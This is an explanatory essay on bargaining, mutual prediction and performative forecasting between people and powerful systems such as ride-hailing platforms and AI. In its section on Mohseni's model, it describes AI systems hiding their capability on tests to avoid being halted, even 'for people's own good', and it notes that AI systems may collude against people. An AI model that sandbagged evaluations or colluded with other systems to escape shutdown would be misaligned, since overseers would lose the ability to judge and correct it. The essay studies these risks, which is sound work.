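A system that people can't follow might still treat them well because it needs them, because they can hurt it, or because it cares about them. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the philosopher Aydin Mohseni puts these possibilities into a bargaining model and asks what would keep people better off than they were before AI. In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, and people get a share x.

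| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ, independence | The fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without people's help |
| α, alignment | The weight the AI puts on people's welfare instead of its own goal, from 0 to 1 |
| δ, conflict cost to people | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people lose if bargaining fails |
| γ, conflict cost to the AI | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its maximum output |
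| x_h | The share people need to be as well off as before AI |
| x̄ | The share that keeps people able to supply the help the AI needs |

Start with an AI that doesn't care about people at all (α = 0). If it gives them a large enough share to keep their help, it produces in proportion to the 1 − x it has left. Without them, it produces in proportion to θ. It therefore gains from a deal only if x is below 1 − θ, while people gain only if x is above x_h. A deal that leaves both better off than they would be without each other exists exactly when

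θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

If AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, people need only a third of them to be as well off as before. Let x̄ be 0.05. An AI that is 50 percent independent would give up as much as half the resources, so a deal is possible, but one that is 80 percent independent would give up at most a fifth, which is less than the third people need. The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition because it raises output with and without people in the same proportion.

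Even when such a deal exists, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if negotiations failed, so if conflict would halve their pre-AI welfare, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power can leave them with about half. The low-cost driver in the trip example is in a similar position when she gets 6 for a trip worth 14.

People can also threaten to destroy a share γ of what the AI could produce. This adds to their other leverage, so an AI without alignment leaves them above their old level only if x_h is below 1 − θ + γ. If the AI is fully independent, people who need a third of the resources must be able to destroy more than a third of its potential output. People who could destroy 40 units would have enough leverage over an AI that could produce 100 (γ = 0.4), but far too little over one that could produce 1,000 (γ = 0.04).

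Once both kinds of leverage are gone, only alignment remains. Mohseni proves that α must then be at least κx_h / (κx_h + b), where κ is the AI's capability, measured as output per unit of resources, and b is people's welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. With x_h at one third, the minimum is 0.84 when κ is 10 and 0.998 when κ is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units, but the required alignment approaches 1 if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to it compared with their value to people, and is lower if its goals can be satisfied.

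If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, the AI can play them off against one another until each group gets only what it would have without a deal. The drivers' pact in the trip example works by preventing this. Control over chips might therefore protect only whoever controls them.

The result on alignment assumes that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A variant that leaves 10 percent to people loses ground to one that leaves nothing, unless monitors take more than 10 percent of the second variant's resources on average. If monitors catch the second variant 30 percent of the time and take half its resources, it loses 15 percent on average and dies out. If they catch it only 10 percent of the time, it loses 5 percent and takes over.

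Mohseni proves all this within the model. The pessimistic forecast also depends on assumptions that Mohseni defends but doesn't prove: as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, bargains harder, and loses less from conflict, while people lose more from it. If new tasks for people keep appearing, AI may continue to need them. And an AI that could get everything it wanted without affecting what people have would leave them no worse off, even if it didn't care about them.

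### Why a capable system might look weak

People who still have leverage need to know when to use it. Mohseni shows how testing the AI's capabilities, the obvious way to find out, can go wrong. Suppose one in five highly capable AIs is misaligned, and running one is worth 10 to people if it is aligned and −100 if it is misaligned. Running a highly capable AI is then worth −12 on average, so people will halt any AI they recognise as highly capable.

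An AI that shows its capability therefore gets nothing. If staying in operation is worth 10 to it, hiding subtracts 1, and evaluators catch half the AIs that hide, then hiding is worth 4 on average. Aligned and misaligned AIs both hide, so people can't tell from their low scores which ones are misaligned. Catching an AI hiding doesn't show that it is misaligned either, since an aligned AI would have done the same. Researchers can already get language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests.

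Mohseni proves this for every equilibrium in which nobody acts at random. The proof assumes that capability is unrelated to alignment and that highly capable AIs are rare enough that people keep running the ones that look weak. It also assumes that AIs gain from hiding. In the example, they wouldn't if evaluators caught 95 percent of the AIs that hid.

In the model, even an aligned AI deceives people, partly for their own good, because it wants to keep running and knows that people would benefit if it did. The model leaves out aligned AIs that also care about honesty or about people's right to decide for themselves, and these might not deceive anyone. Mohseni recommends that people not base the decision to halt an AI on capability alone, because that rule gives every capable AI a reason to hide its capability.

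### Giving the managing side less to work with

People could also narrow the knowledge gap by reducing what the managing side knows about them. The GDPR requires data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the data needed for a particular purpose. A platform that never stored a driver's refusals couldn't use them to work out the lowest pay that driver would accept. This protects drivers even if they understand nothing about the system, but they have to trust the platform or a regulator to make sure the data is gone. Another drawback is that a union can't use pay records the platform has deleted.

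Obfuscation means producing misleading, false or ambiguous data to confuse whoever collects it, or to make separating good data from bad slower and more expensive. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, who study media and technology, developed the idea in *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*. They argue that people can't just refuse to hand over data, because so many necessary transactions require it. In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, they write that those who know about us have power over us, and that obfuscation may be the best digital weapon people have.

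AdNauseam, a browser extension that Nissenbaum helped create, hides adverts and automatically clicks on them so that an advertising network can't tell what the user likes. Her co-creator Daniel Howe points out in *Surveillance Countermeasures* that a company may be able to filter out false data from a few individuals, but will find it much harder when tens of thousands of people produce it.

Drivers could do something similar by accepting and refusing offers partly at random. In the trip example, individual offers pay off for the platform only if its predictions are right more than 62.5 percent of the time, so drivers could all get 9 again by pushing its accuracy below that, without becoming completely unpredictable. But a driver who refuses at random also turns down good trips, and she gains little unless many others do the same.

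In *Privacy's Trust Gap* (2017), the law professors Richards and Hartzog object that obfuscation can be at most second best to rules that make companies process data safely. That seems right where such rules exist and somebody enforces them.

Language models make personal facts harder to hide because they can infer them from text that doesn't state them. *Beyond Memorization* (2023), an early study, found that models could infer attributes such as location and income from Reddit profiles. They reached up to 85 percent accuracy on the first guess, at about a hundredth of the cost of using people.

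Removing the obvious clues doesn't prevent this, as Zaman and Garimella (2026) found in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves. An openly available AI model then guessed each person's country, gender and age group. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common country would score 0.26. For country and gender, the model typically needed only the first 5 percent of a person's history.

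The model was also badly wrong about some people. It treated technical questions as a sign that the person asking was a man, classified about half of the women as men, and put nobody aged 45 or over in the right age group. An inference can therefore harm someone whether it is right or wrong, and she may never learn that anyone made it. Zaman and Garimella argue that privacy law protects the data people hand over much better than it protects them from what companies infer. The rulings on credit scores give people some rights over such inferences, but only when somebody bases an important decision on the inference.

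Pseudonyms also protect people less than they used to. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an AI agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News after removing direct identifiers. It correctly named 226 of them, and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A skilled investigator would have noticed the same clues, so the main change is the lower price. These users had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, which probably makes them easier to identify than people who are trying to hide.

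Most people are not good at hiding such clues. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans to rewrite short texts so that an AI model could no longer infer a particular fact about the writer. Participants succeeded in 28 percent of cases. Paraphrasing was the most common tactic and the least effective. Vaguer or more ambiguous wording worked better. ChatGPT did better than the participants, so people may need AI to help them hide personal facts from other AI systems.

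Models with stronger reasoning can also infer more from the same records. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), stronger models recovered more personal attributes than weaker ones from the same conversations with AI assistants. But conversations revealed less when the assistant had no memory of earlier sessions, so limiting data still helped. This favours deletion over obfuscation, because a better model may learn to filter out false data but can't read deleted records. It may also find more in old records than anyone expected when people agreed to their collection.

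### Supervising experts nobody can match

The main reply to the pessimists is that people have always depended on experts they can't match. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, but she can ask how earlier patients did, get a second opinion and go elsewhere. Rost discusses two philosophers who explain why this is reasonable. John Hardwig argued that outsiders can rely on experts because experts work among peers who question them. Alvin Goldman listed signs outsiders can use to judge an expert, including performance against rivals, agreement from other experts, past accuracy and conflicts of interest.

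Rost thinks these signs stop working for frontier AI, because it has no comparable peers and much of its track record comes from tests it can game. That goes too far for today's systems, since several companies build frontier models and one model can criticise another's answers, as in debate. A dispatch system's record also consists mostly of real trips and pay, which drivers can compare with those from before it arrived. The comparison becomes less reliable if the system changes the market so much that nobody can tell what pay would have been without it.

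Rival systems would help people more with judging than with bargaining. Mohseni shows that when AIs compete for people's help, they bid people's share up to at most 1 − θ, which is zero if none of the AIs needs people.

Today's gaps do seem limited. Rost attributes most of the failures in existing arrangements to ordinary problems that governments know how to fix, such as trade secrecy, weak enforcement and staff shortages. An expert with the right data can still understand a ride-hailing company's pricing. Disclosure is therefore still worth pursuing now, though the pessimistic view is a good reason to secure other protections before people need them. A party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms later, so Mohseni wants binding commitments in place while people can still halt the AI.

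A revocable mandate also has to stay revocable in practice. Drivers and passengers might win the right to dismiss a dispatch system, but if the human dispatchers had left years earlier and nobody had kept a replacement ready, dismissing it would stop every trip in the city.

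## Whether two parties can each predict the other

Even if drivers had all the ride-hailing company's records and models, and equally powerful computers, the two sides might not be able to predict each other perfectly, so a knowledge gap could remain. Philosophers and mathematicians have studied whether perfect mutual prediction is possible even in principle. Broadly, it is possible when both sides benefit from being predictable, but it fails when one gains by surprising the other.

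### Doing the opposite of a prediction

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that some people's choices are unpredictable however much the predictor knows. He had in mind a counterpredictive person, who would choose even her worst option over her best to surprise the predictor.

A driver could easily be in this position. Say she spends Friday evenings waiting for trips at either the airport or the station. If the company foresees her choice, she earns 20 an hour at the airport or 18 at the station. If it doesn't, she earns 5 more at either, because the company saves its lowest offers for the place where it expects her. Even her lower unforeseen rate, 23 at the station, is higher than her best foreseen rate, 20 at the airport.

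The driver could toss a coin, in which case the company would be right half the time and she would average 21.5 an hour. If she knows what data the company has and can do the same calculation, she could instead work out where it expects her and go to the other place. By Scriven's formula, this beats choosing at random by u/n, where u is the value of a surprise and n is the number of options. Her gain is 2.5 an hour, but with ten places to choose from it would be only 0.5.

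Scriven's proof starts from the assumption that the company's data correctly imply that she will go to the airport. She has the same data, so she reaches the same conclusion and goes to the station instead, which contradicts the assumption. So the data must imply either a false prediction or none. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the company, because she can work it out for herself.

It doesn't help the company to expect her to be contrary and reverse its prediction, because she can copy the reversal too and do the opposite of its final prediction. But when several companies are predicting her, Scriven points out that she can prove wrong at most one fewer of them than she has options. If she can go only to the airport or the station, and one company predicts each, one of them will be right.

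The proof also requires the driver to know what the company knows, and real drivers don't. Scriven replies that using secret data tends to reveal that the predictor has them. If the company keeps acting on good predictions, the driver will notice and switch to a better method or to tossing a coin. He therefore advises a predictor with secret data to save them until the gain from using them is very large. That may suit a general planning one decisive attack, but a platform that earns money from thousands of small pricing decisions can't easily wait.

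### Whoever can finish the calculation

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found that Scriven's proof rests on the hidden assumption that the company and the driver can both finish their calculations. They called this the Compatibility Premise. But the company and the driver each have to work out what the other will calculate, so each one's task grows with the other's.

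Suppose that to predict the other, each side needs 10 more units of computing power than the other has. If the company has 100 units and the driver has 50, the company needs only 60, so it can finish its prediction. The driver would need 110 to finish hers, so she can't find out what to avoid, and the company predicts her correctly. If she has 100 and the company has 50, the company can't finish and has to guess. If they have 100 and 105, neither can finish. Both could finish only if each had at least 10 units more than the other, which is impossible. Lewis and Richardson compare this to an arms race, in which the number of weapons each country needs depends on how many the other has.

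On their account, for any company there could be a driver it can't predict, but for any driver there could also be a company that can predict her. So it doesn't follow that there could be a driver whom no company could predict, which is what Scriven wanted to show.

Scriven could try to rescue his argument by giving the driver unlimited time to finish calculating before she chooses. Lewis and Richardson reply that the company could then have unlimited time too, and the two would calculate forever. In practice, the managing side often sets the deadline. If an app gives a driver fifteen seconds to accept a trip, she has fifteen seconds to work out what the company expects, while the company may have done its calculation the night before.

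Even if both sides had identical data, a difference in computing power could determine which side can predict the other. This is good support for the pessimistic view that the insight of the people being managed into the system can't keep up with its insight into them, at least when one side wants to predict and the other wants to avoid being predicted.

Lewis and Richardson show only that Scriven gave no reason to think both sides can finish their predictions. They don't prove that it's impossible. Real predictors also take shortcuts. A company might learn from past Fridays that a driver usually goes to the station after a bad Thursday, without reproducing any of her reasoning. She might find shortcuts too, but the company has more records to search.

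The weaker side can still toss a coin, because that takes no computing power. She won't know what the company is thinking, but the company can't predict her better than chance. In the Friday example she averages 21.5 with a coin, compared with 20 if the company always foresees that she will be at the airport. A party that is badly outmatched in reasoning can therefore protect itself a little without any insight into the other side, though in this example it gives up the extra 2.5 that insight would have brought.

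### If the company has to reveal its prediction

A computing advantage does not help a predictor that has to reveal its prediction before the other side acts. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. The box is easy to build and understand.

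In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could foresee everything because it knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle. Even that intelligence would predict the box's behavior wrongly if it had to feed its prediction into the box. More speed wouldn't help, because the light always comes on after the prediction goes in. Ismael distinguishes this case from Scriven's, in which the driver has to work out the prediction herself and speed matters a great deal.

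Later philosophers have explained the puzzle by distinguishing predictors inside the world from those outside it. Let P be the prediction and A the box's action, with 0 for green and 1 for red, and let the box be built so that A = 1 − P. A correct prediction needs P = A, and therefore P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. An outside observer's prediction never reaches the box, so an observer who knows that the inside predictor will give up and say 0 can correctly predict 1. The inside predictor may also realise that the light will be red, but it can't announce this without making it false.

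A company that locked its forecasts in a drawer would be much like the outside observer. But a forecast earns money only if the company acts on it, and people can learn from what the company does. Scriven gives the example of an insurer that refuses to cover a motorist with a terrible record. The motorist can tell that the insurer expects another accident, and may drive more carefully and prove it wrong. Similarly, a driver who gets an offer of 6 can guess that the company expects her to take it. The more a managing side uses its predictions, the more it exposes them. (Exposure doesn't always make a prediction fail, since some announced predictions help to bring about what they predict.)

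Another explanation relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that ran the first to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. A counterpredictive driver looks like another version of this second program. Turing's proof probably explains some cases, such as two reasoners who each wait for the other to finish. It doesn't explain the box with two lights, because the box always stops and an outsider can quickly work out what it will do.

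Ismael adds that a predictor inside the world can never be sure it has all the relevant facts. However many it collects, they determine what happens next only if nothing else interferes, and collecting more can't rule out interference. For example, a company might have a record of every trip a driver has ever made and still not foresee the phone call that sends her home early.

### Bob, Alice and a pair of questions

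In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert proved a limit on mutual prediction that does not depend on either party being contrary, slow or short of time. The limit also applies to observation, memory and control, because Wolpert treats each as a way of getting the right answer to a question.

His definitions start from U, the set of all possible histories of the universe. A device is a pair of functions (X, Y) on U. X is the setup, meaning how someone has configured the device, including which question it has to answer. Y is the conclusion, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Γ is whatever the device is meant to find out, such as tomorrow's weather.

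The device weakly infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history u with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise.

For each question such as "Will it rain?" or "Will it snow?", some configuration of the device guarantees a correct answer. The standard is weak because a device meets it even if it was working on a different question and got this one right by accident.

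One device weakly infers another if it weakly infers the other's conclusion. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proved that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) illustrates the theorem with two people, Bob and Alice. Someone asks Bob, "Is Alice thinking yes?" and asks Alice, "Is Bob not thinking yes?" Each answers by thinking yes or no, so there are four possible outcomes.

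| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Only Bob |
| Yes | No | Only Alice |
| No | Yes | Only Alice |
| No | No | Only Bob |

Bob is right when the two answers match, and Alice is right when they differ, so exactly one of them is right every time. Suppose each could infer the other. Each would then have a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to their own question. Because Bob and Alice are distinguishable, both setups can occur in the same history. In that history both would have to be right, which is impossible because their answers can't both match and differ.

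More computing power wouldn't change this result. It holds even in a universe without randomness, and even if Bob and Alice answer after the event or someone has programmed the correct answers into their computers. If the company and the union each had a prediction system, and the systems could be configured independently, at least one would sometimes be wrong about the other.

In any set of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others. If two of them could, they would infer each other, which two distinguishable devices cannot do. If a company, a union and a regulator each had a system that tried to predict the other two, at most one of the three systems could infer both of the others.

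Wolpert also considers a more demanding ability, called strong inference, in which one device can force another into any chosen setup and correctly answer any question about the conclusion that follows. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Platforms come closer to strong inference than drivers do, because a platform can vary a driver's offers and see how she responds, while she cannot set the platform's goals.

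The theorem doesn't determine which side fails. It is consistent with a union inferring the company while the company can't infer the union, and with both failing. It also doesn't cover devices whose setups depend on each other. If a union's model ran on the company's servers and the company controlled the model's settings, the two might be able to infer each other, though this would be of little benefit to the union.

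### Good odds instead of a guarantee

Weak inference requires a correct answer in every history, including those that almost never happen. People can get by with much less, and listing the questions that Bob and Alice might each face about the other helps show how much less.

| | Alice faces "Is Bob thinking yes?" | Alice faces "Is Bob not thinking yes?" |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob faces "Is Alice thinking yes?"** | Both are right if their answers match | Exactly one is right |
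| **Bob faces "Is Alice not thinking yes?"** | Exactly one is right | Both are right if their answers differ |

Both parties can be right when they face the same question, so if they rarely face different ones, both can nearly always be right. In a version of one of Wolpert's examples, Bob and Alice both face the first question 94 percent of the time, and each of the other three combinations comes up 2 percent of the time. Bob and Alice can then each be right 98 percent of the time.

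The limit is much tighter if two separate coin tosses decide which questions they face. They then face different questions half the time, and one of them is wrong whenever that happens. Their success rates therefore add up to at most 150 percent. Each could be right 75 percent of the time, or one could always be right while the other did no better than chance. If accuracy is measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the product of their accuracies is at most 1/4, a limit Wolpert compares to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in quantum physics.

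The Friday contest is even worse for mutual prediction because the company and the driver want opposite things. The company succeeds if the driver is where it expected, and she succeeds if she isn't, so their success rates add up to 100 percent and one can improve only if the other gets worse. By contrast, a driver and a passenger trying to find each other at a busy airport want to be in the same place, and both can succeed every time.

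Most dealings between a platform and its drivers involve both cooperation and competition. Both sides gain if a driver goes where there are passengers, but they compete over how much she earns for it. She would benefit a good deal from being right nine times in ten about whether refusing a trip will lower her next offer. Since she doesn't need guaranteed answers to every possible question about the company, Wolpert's theorem is a poor reason to give up on trying to predict it.

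### Programs that read each other

Some parties do better if they can predict each other. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose a platform cooperates by paying according to an agreed rule, and a union cooperates by keeping enough drivers on the road. The table shows made-up payoffs, with the platform's first.

| | Union cooperates | Union defects |
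|---|---|---|
| **Platform cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Platform defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The platform earns more by defecting, whether the union cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the union. If they play once and choose independently, both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) notes that reading the code makes commitments credible in a way the ordinary game doesn't allow.

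Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If the platform and the union both submit it, each gets 3. If the union switches to a program that always defects, the texts no longer match, so the platform's program defects too and the union gets 1. If the union switches to a program that always cooperates, it gets 0. Neither side gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

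The drawback is that the programs have to match exactly. If the union's programmer adds a blank line, both sides defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a sturdier program, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs play each other, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on until one cooperates outright. With ε at 5 percent, this takes 20 runs on average. Each earlier run then copies that cooperation, so both sides cooperate. A program that always defected against this one would average only 1.2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

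Other programs look for a mathematical proof of what the opponent will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies one called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that is going to defect, so nobody can take advantage of it.

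When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what would happen, around 95 percent guessed that both programs would run out of time and defect.

The two programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Suppose a proof system can show that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb proved that the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". The system can show from the programs' code that if this statement has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length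 then guarantees that such a proof exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

The same logic applies to CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), a program that seems kinder because it defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD, given enough room to search, prove that they will both defect, and so they do.

Critch and colleagues conjectured, but couldn't prove, that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a specific proof system, and the result was checked with the proof checker Lean. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and in this system it also turns any proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices, and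 since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

Critch and colleagues think institutions could behave in similar ways. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to be sure of betrayal. If they then reveal their inner workings, each may find good reason to expect betrayal. Critch and colleagues advise organisations to adopt a policy before such disclosure of cooperating once they know the other side will. This is an analogy, since no organisation follows its rules as exactly as a program does.

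The analogy suggests a policy for the managed side. A union could announce that its members will accept the platform's terms only if its experts can verify that the pricing code follows the agreed rule. The experts wouldn't have to understand the rest of the system. The union would treat code that was too tangled to check as if it broke the rule, so the platform would have a reason to write code that outsiders could read, and would have to do most of the work of making it readable. This depends on the union having leverage, because a platform that could easily replace the drivers would ignore the announcement.

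It also depends on the platform running the code it shows. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that see only part of each other. They proved that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other sees, and neither chooses at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game without transparency. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect. A platform could change its behavior unseen by showing the union one pricing program and running another. So could a system that behaved well on every test an inspector tried and differently on everything else. Drivers could cheat too, for instance by promising to refuse low offers and then quietly accepting them.

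Even full transparency makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone. In computer experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that evolved over time.

They regard this partly as a danger, because cooperation between AI systems can be collusion against people. Debate, for example, works only if two AI systems really oppose each other, and systems that can read each other may find it easier to agree on a false answer. Rival platforms could collude in a similar way. If the law made them all publish their pricing code, each could write a program that paid drivers 6 as long as the others' programs did the same.

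## Whether a prediction stays true once people are told it

A platform required to publish its forecasts might object that publishing them would make them wrong. If it announced that the airport would be short of drivers on Friday night, drivers would go there and there would be no shortage.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern made a similar argument in 1928, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*. An economic forecast with authority and reach changes how people act, and so changes the economy it was meant to describe. Astronomers don't have this problem, because the moon doesn't react to forecasts of an eclipse. An economist could correct a forecast to allow for people's reactions, but people would then react to the corrected forecast, and so on forever.

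A forecast is self-defeating when people's response to it makes it false. For example, a navigation app that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, and the road fills up. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and puts it at the top of the page, where she is more likely to click on it.

Keeping a forecast from the people it concerns can't fully protect its accuracy, because anyone else who acts on it can change the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give two examples from hospitals. When a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps her out of hospital. When a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and he then dies.

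### Announcing a number that comes true

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can sometimes avoid Morgenstern's regress. If R(p) is the outcome after a forecaster announces p, the announcement is correct when R(p) = p.

Simon wrote about elections. Suppose voters favour an underdog, so a candidate does worse the better she is expected to do. If a pollster announces that she will get a share p of the vote, she actually gets R(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p. If he announces 70 percent, she gets 42 percent. If he announces 42 percent, she gets about 53 percent. But if he announces 50 percent, she gets 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, so his forecast is correct.

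Such a number exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that the result never jumps as the announcement changes. If the pollster announces 0, the result can't be lower than he said, and if he announces 100 percent, it can't be higher. Because the result never jumps, it must equal the announcement at some point from 0 to 100 percent. The more general Brouwer fixed-point theorem shows the same for forecasts of several things at once, such as many prices.

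The pollster doesn't have to find the number by trial and error, though in this example he could, because repeated corrections give 70, 42, 53, 49 and 51 percent, which approach 50. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the theorem depended on corrections converging like this, but Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it. If R(p) were 1 − p, a pollster who started at 70 percent and kept correcting his forecast would alternate between 70 and 30 forever, but a forecast of 50 would still come true the first time he announced it.

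He does need to know R, which is hard. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so forecasters may never find the right number even if it exists. If voters reacted half as strongly, so that R(p) = 0.7 − 0.2p, announcing 50 percent would produce 60 percent, and the correct announcement would be about 58 percent. A platform can learn R more easily than most pollsters can, because it can experiment on its drivers.

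### When people don't respond smoothly

Critics objected that Simon should not have treated people's choices as continuous. In a letter to a newspaper, *In short*, the cosmologist John Barrow (1998) wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". This is strictly right, since a candidate can get 500 or 501 votes but nothing in between. But the resulting error is small in a large electorate if voters change their minds at different announced numbers. With a million such voters, some announcement will be correct to within about one vote.

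The objection is much more serious if many people change their minds at the same predicted number, because a small change in the prediction can then make the result jump. Mathematics can't rule this out. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes the related criticism that Simon's proof depends mainly on a sociological claim.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that correct public forecasts can also fail to exist in an otherwise well-behaved market where people trade under uncertainty, unless the forecasts are based on a very narrow class of data. This is a problem for a managing side whose advantage comes from using as much data as it can, though a result about markets may not apply to one company's forecasts about its drivers.

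The hardest case is a group of people who, like the counterpredictive box with two lights, always do the opposite of the prediction they hear. Suppose a platform announces what share of its drivers will go to the airport. If it says half or less, they all expect short queues and go. If it says more than half, they all stay away, so no number it announces can come true. If the platform announced last week's result each week, the share would alternate between 0 and 100 percent forever.

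Real responses can jump too, particularly where an organisation acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In data from public schools in Wisconsin, the graduation rate jumps at that threshold.

One solution is to forecast what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if many Covid cases are forecast and does nothing if few are. Distancing prevents the cases, and doing nothing lets them rise, so either forecast turns out wrong. The forecaster can instead say that there will be few cases with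 distancing and many without. Both statements hold whatever the government decides, as long as the forecast affects cases only through that decision.

A platform could similarly tell drivers how long they would wait at the airport if 100 of them went, and how long if 500 did. Drivers would learn more from this than from a single number, because they could also use it in situations that hadn't come up yet.

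### Tossing a coin between two forecasts

If the platform wants to keep forecasting the share itself, it can randomise its forecasts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that randomised forecasts can be accurate in a fairly demanding sense, however people respond to them.

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning, begun in 2020, that studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict. Its central concept is the distribution map D, which gives the data a company would see after adopting a prediction rule f. In Perdomo's version, the rule takes a person's features x, such as her past trips, and produces a prediction p. The outcome y, a number between 0 and 1, can depend on x and p in any way, even discontinuously. The company doesn't know D and can learn about it only by making predictions and observing the outcomes.

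A rule is performatively multicalibrated, to within an error ε, if

|E[ c(x, p)(y − p) ]| ≤ ε for every test c in a chosen set C.

Here E is the average over people, predictions and the outcomes that follow. A test can give some people or predictions more weight than others. The simplest test gives everyone a weight of 1, so it only checks that predictions match outcomes on average, as the 1954 proofs did.

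Suppose a platform predicts that every driver will accept an offer with probability 0.7. Half of the drivers work nights and accept 50 percent of the time, and the other half work days and accept 90 percent of the time. The prediction passes the simplest test because the average acceptance rate across all drivers is 70 percent. A test that counts only the night drivers gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.1, so the prediction fails that test if the tolerance ε is smaller than 0.1.

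Randomising helps in the earlier example of the drivers who always do the opposite. Each Friday the platform tosses a coin and announces either 50 or 51 percent. Everyone goes to the airport when it announces 50, and no one goes when it announces 51. Over many Fridays, the announcements average 50.5 percent and attendance averages 50 percent. If the platform uses 50 and 50.1 percent instead, the averages are closer still.

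No single announcement is right, so "accurate" has a limited meaning here. A driver who noticed that an announcement of 50 always fills the airport and 51 always empties it could predict every Friday perfectly. Perdomo's guarantees for particular algorithms avoid this problem by using tests that change smoothly with p and so can't give very different results for two almost identical predictions.

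Such predictions are also practical to compute. One algorithm makes a prediction, observes the outcome, and chooses its next prediction so that its past errors on similar people and similar predictions roughly cancel out. After n rounds, the company keeps all the rules it has used and picks one at random for each new person. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test in a finite set of |C| tests is at most

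√( |C| / n ) + 4√( (ln|C| + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

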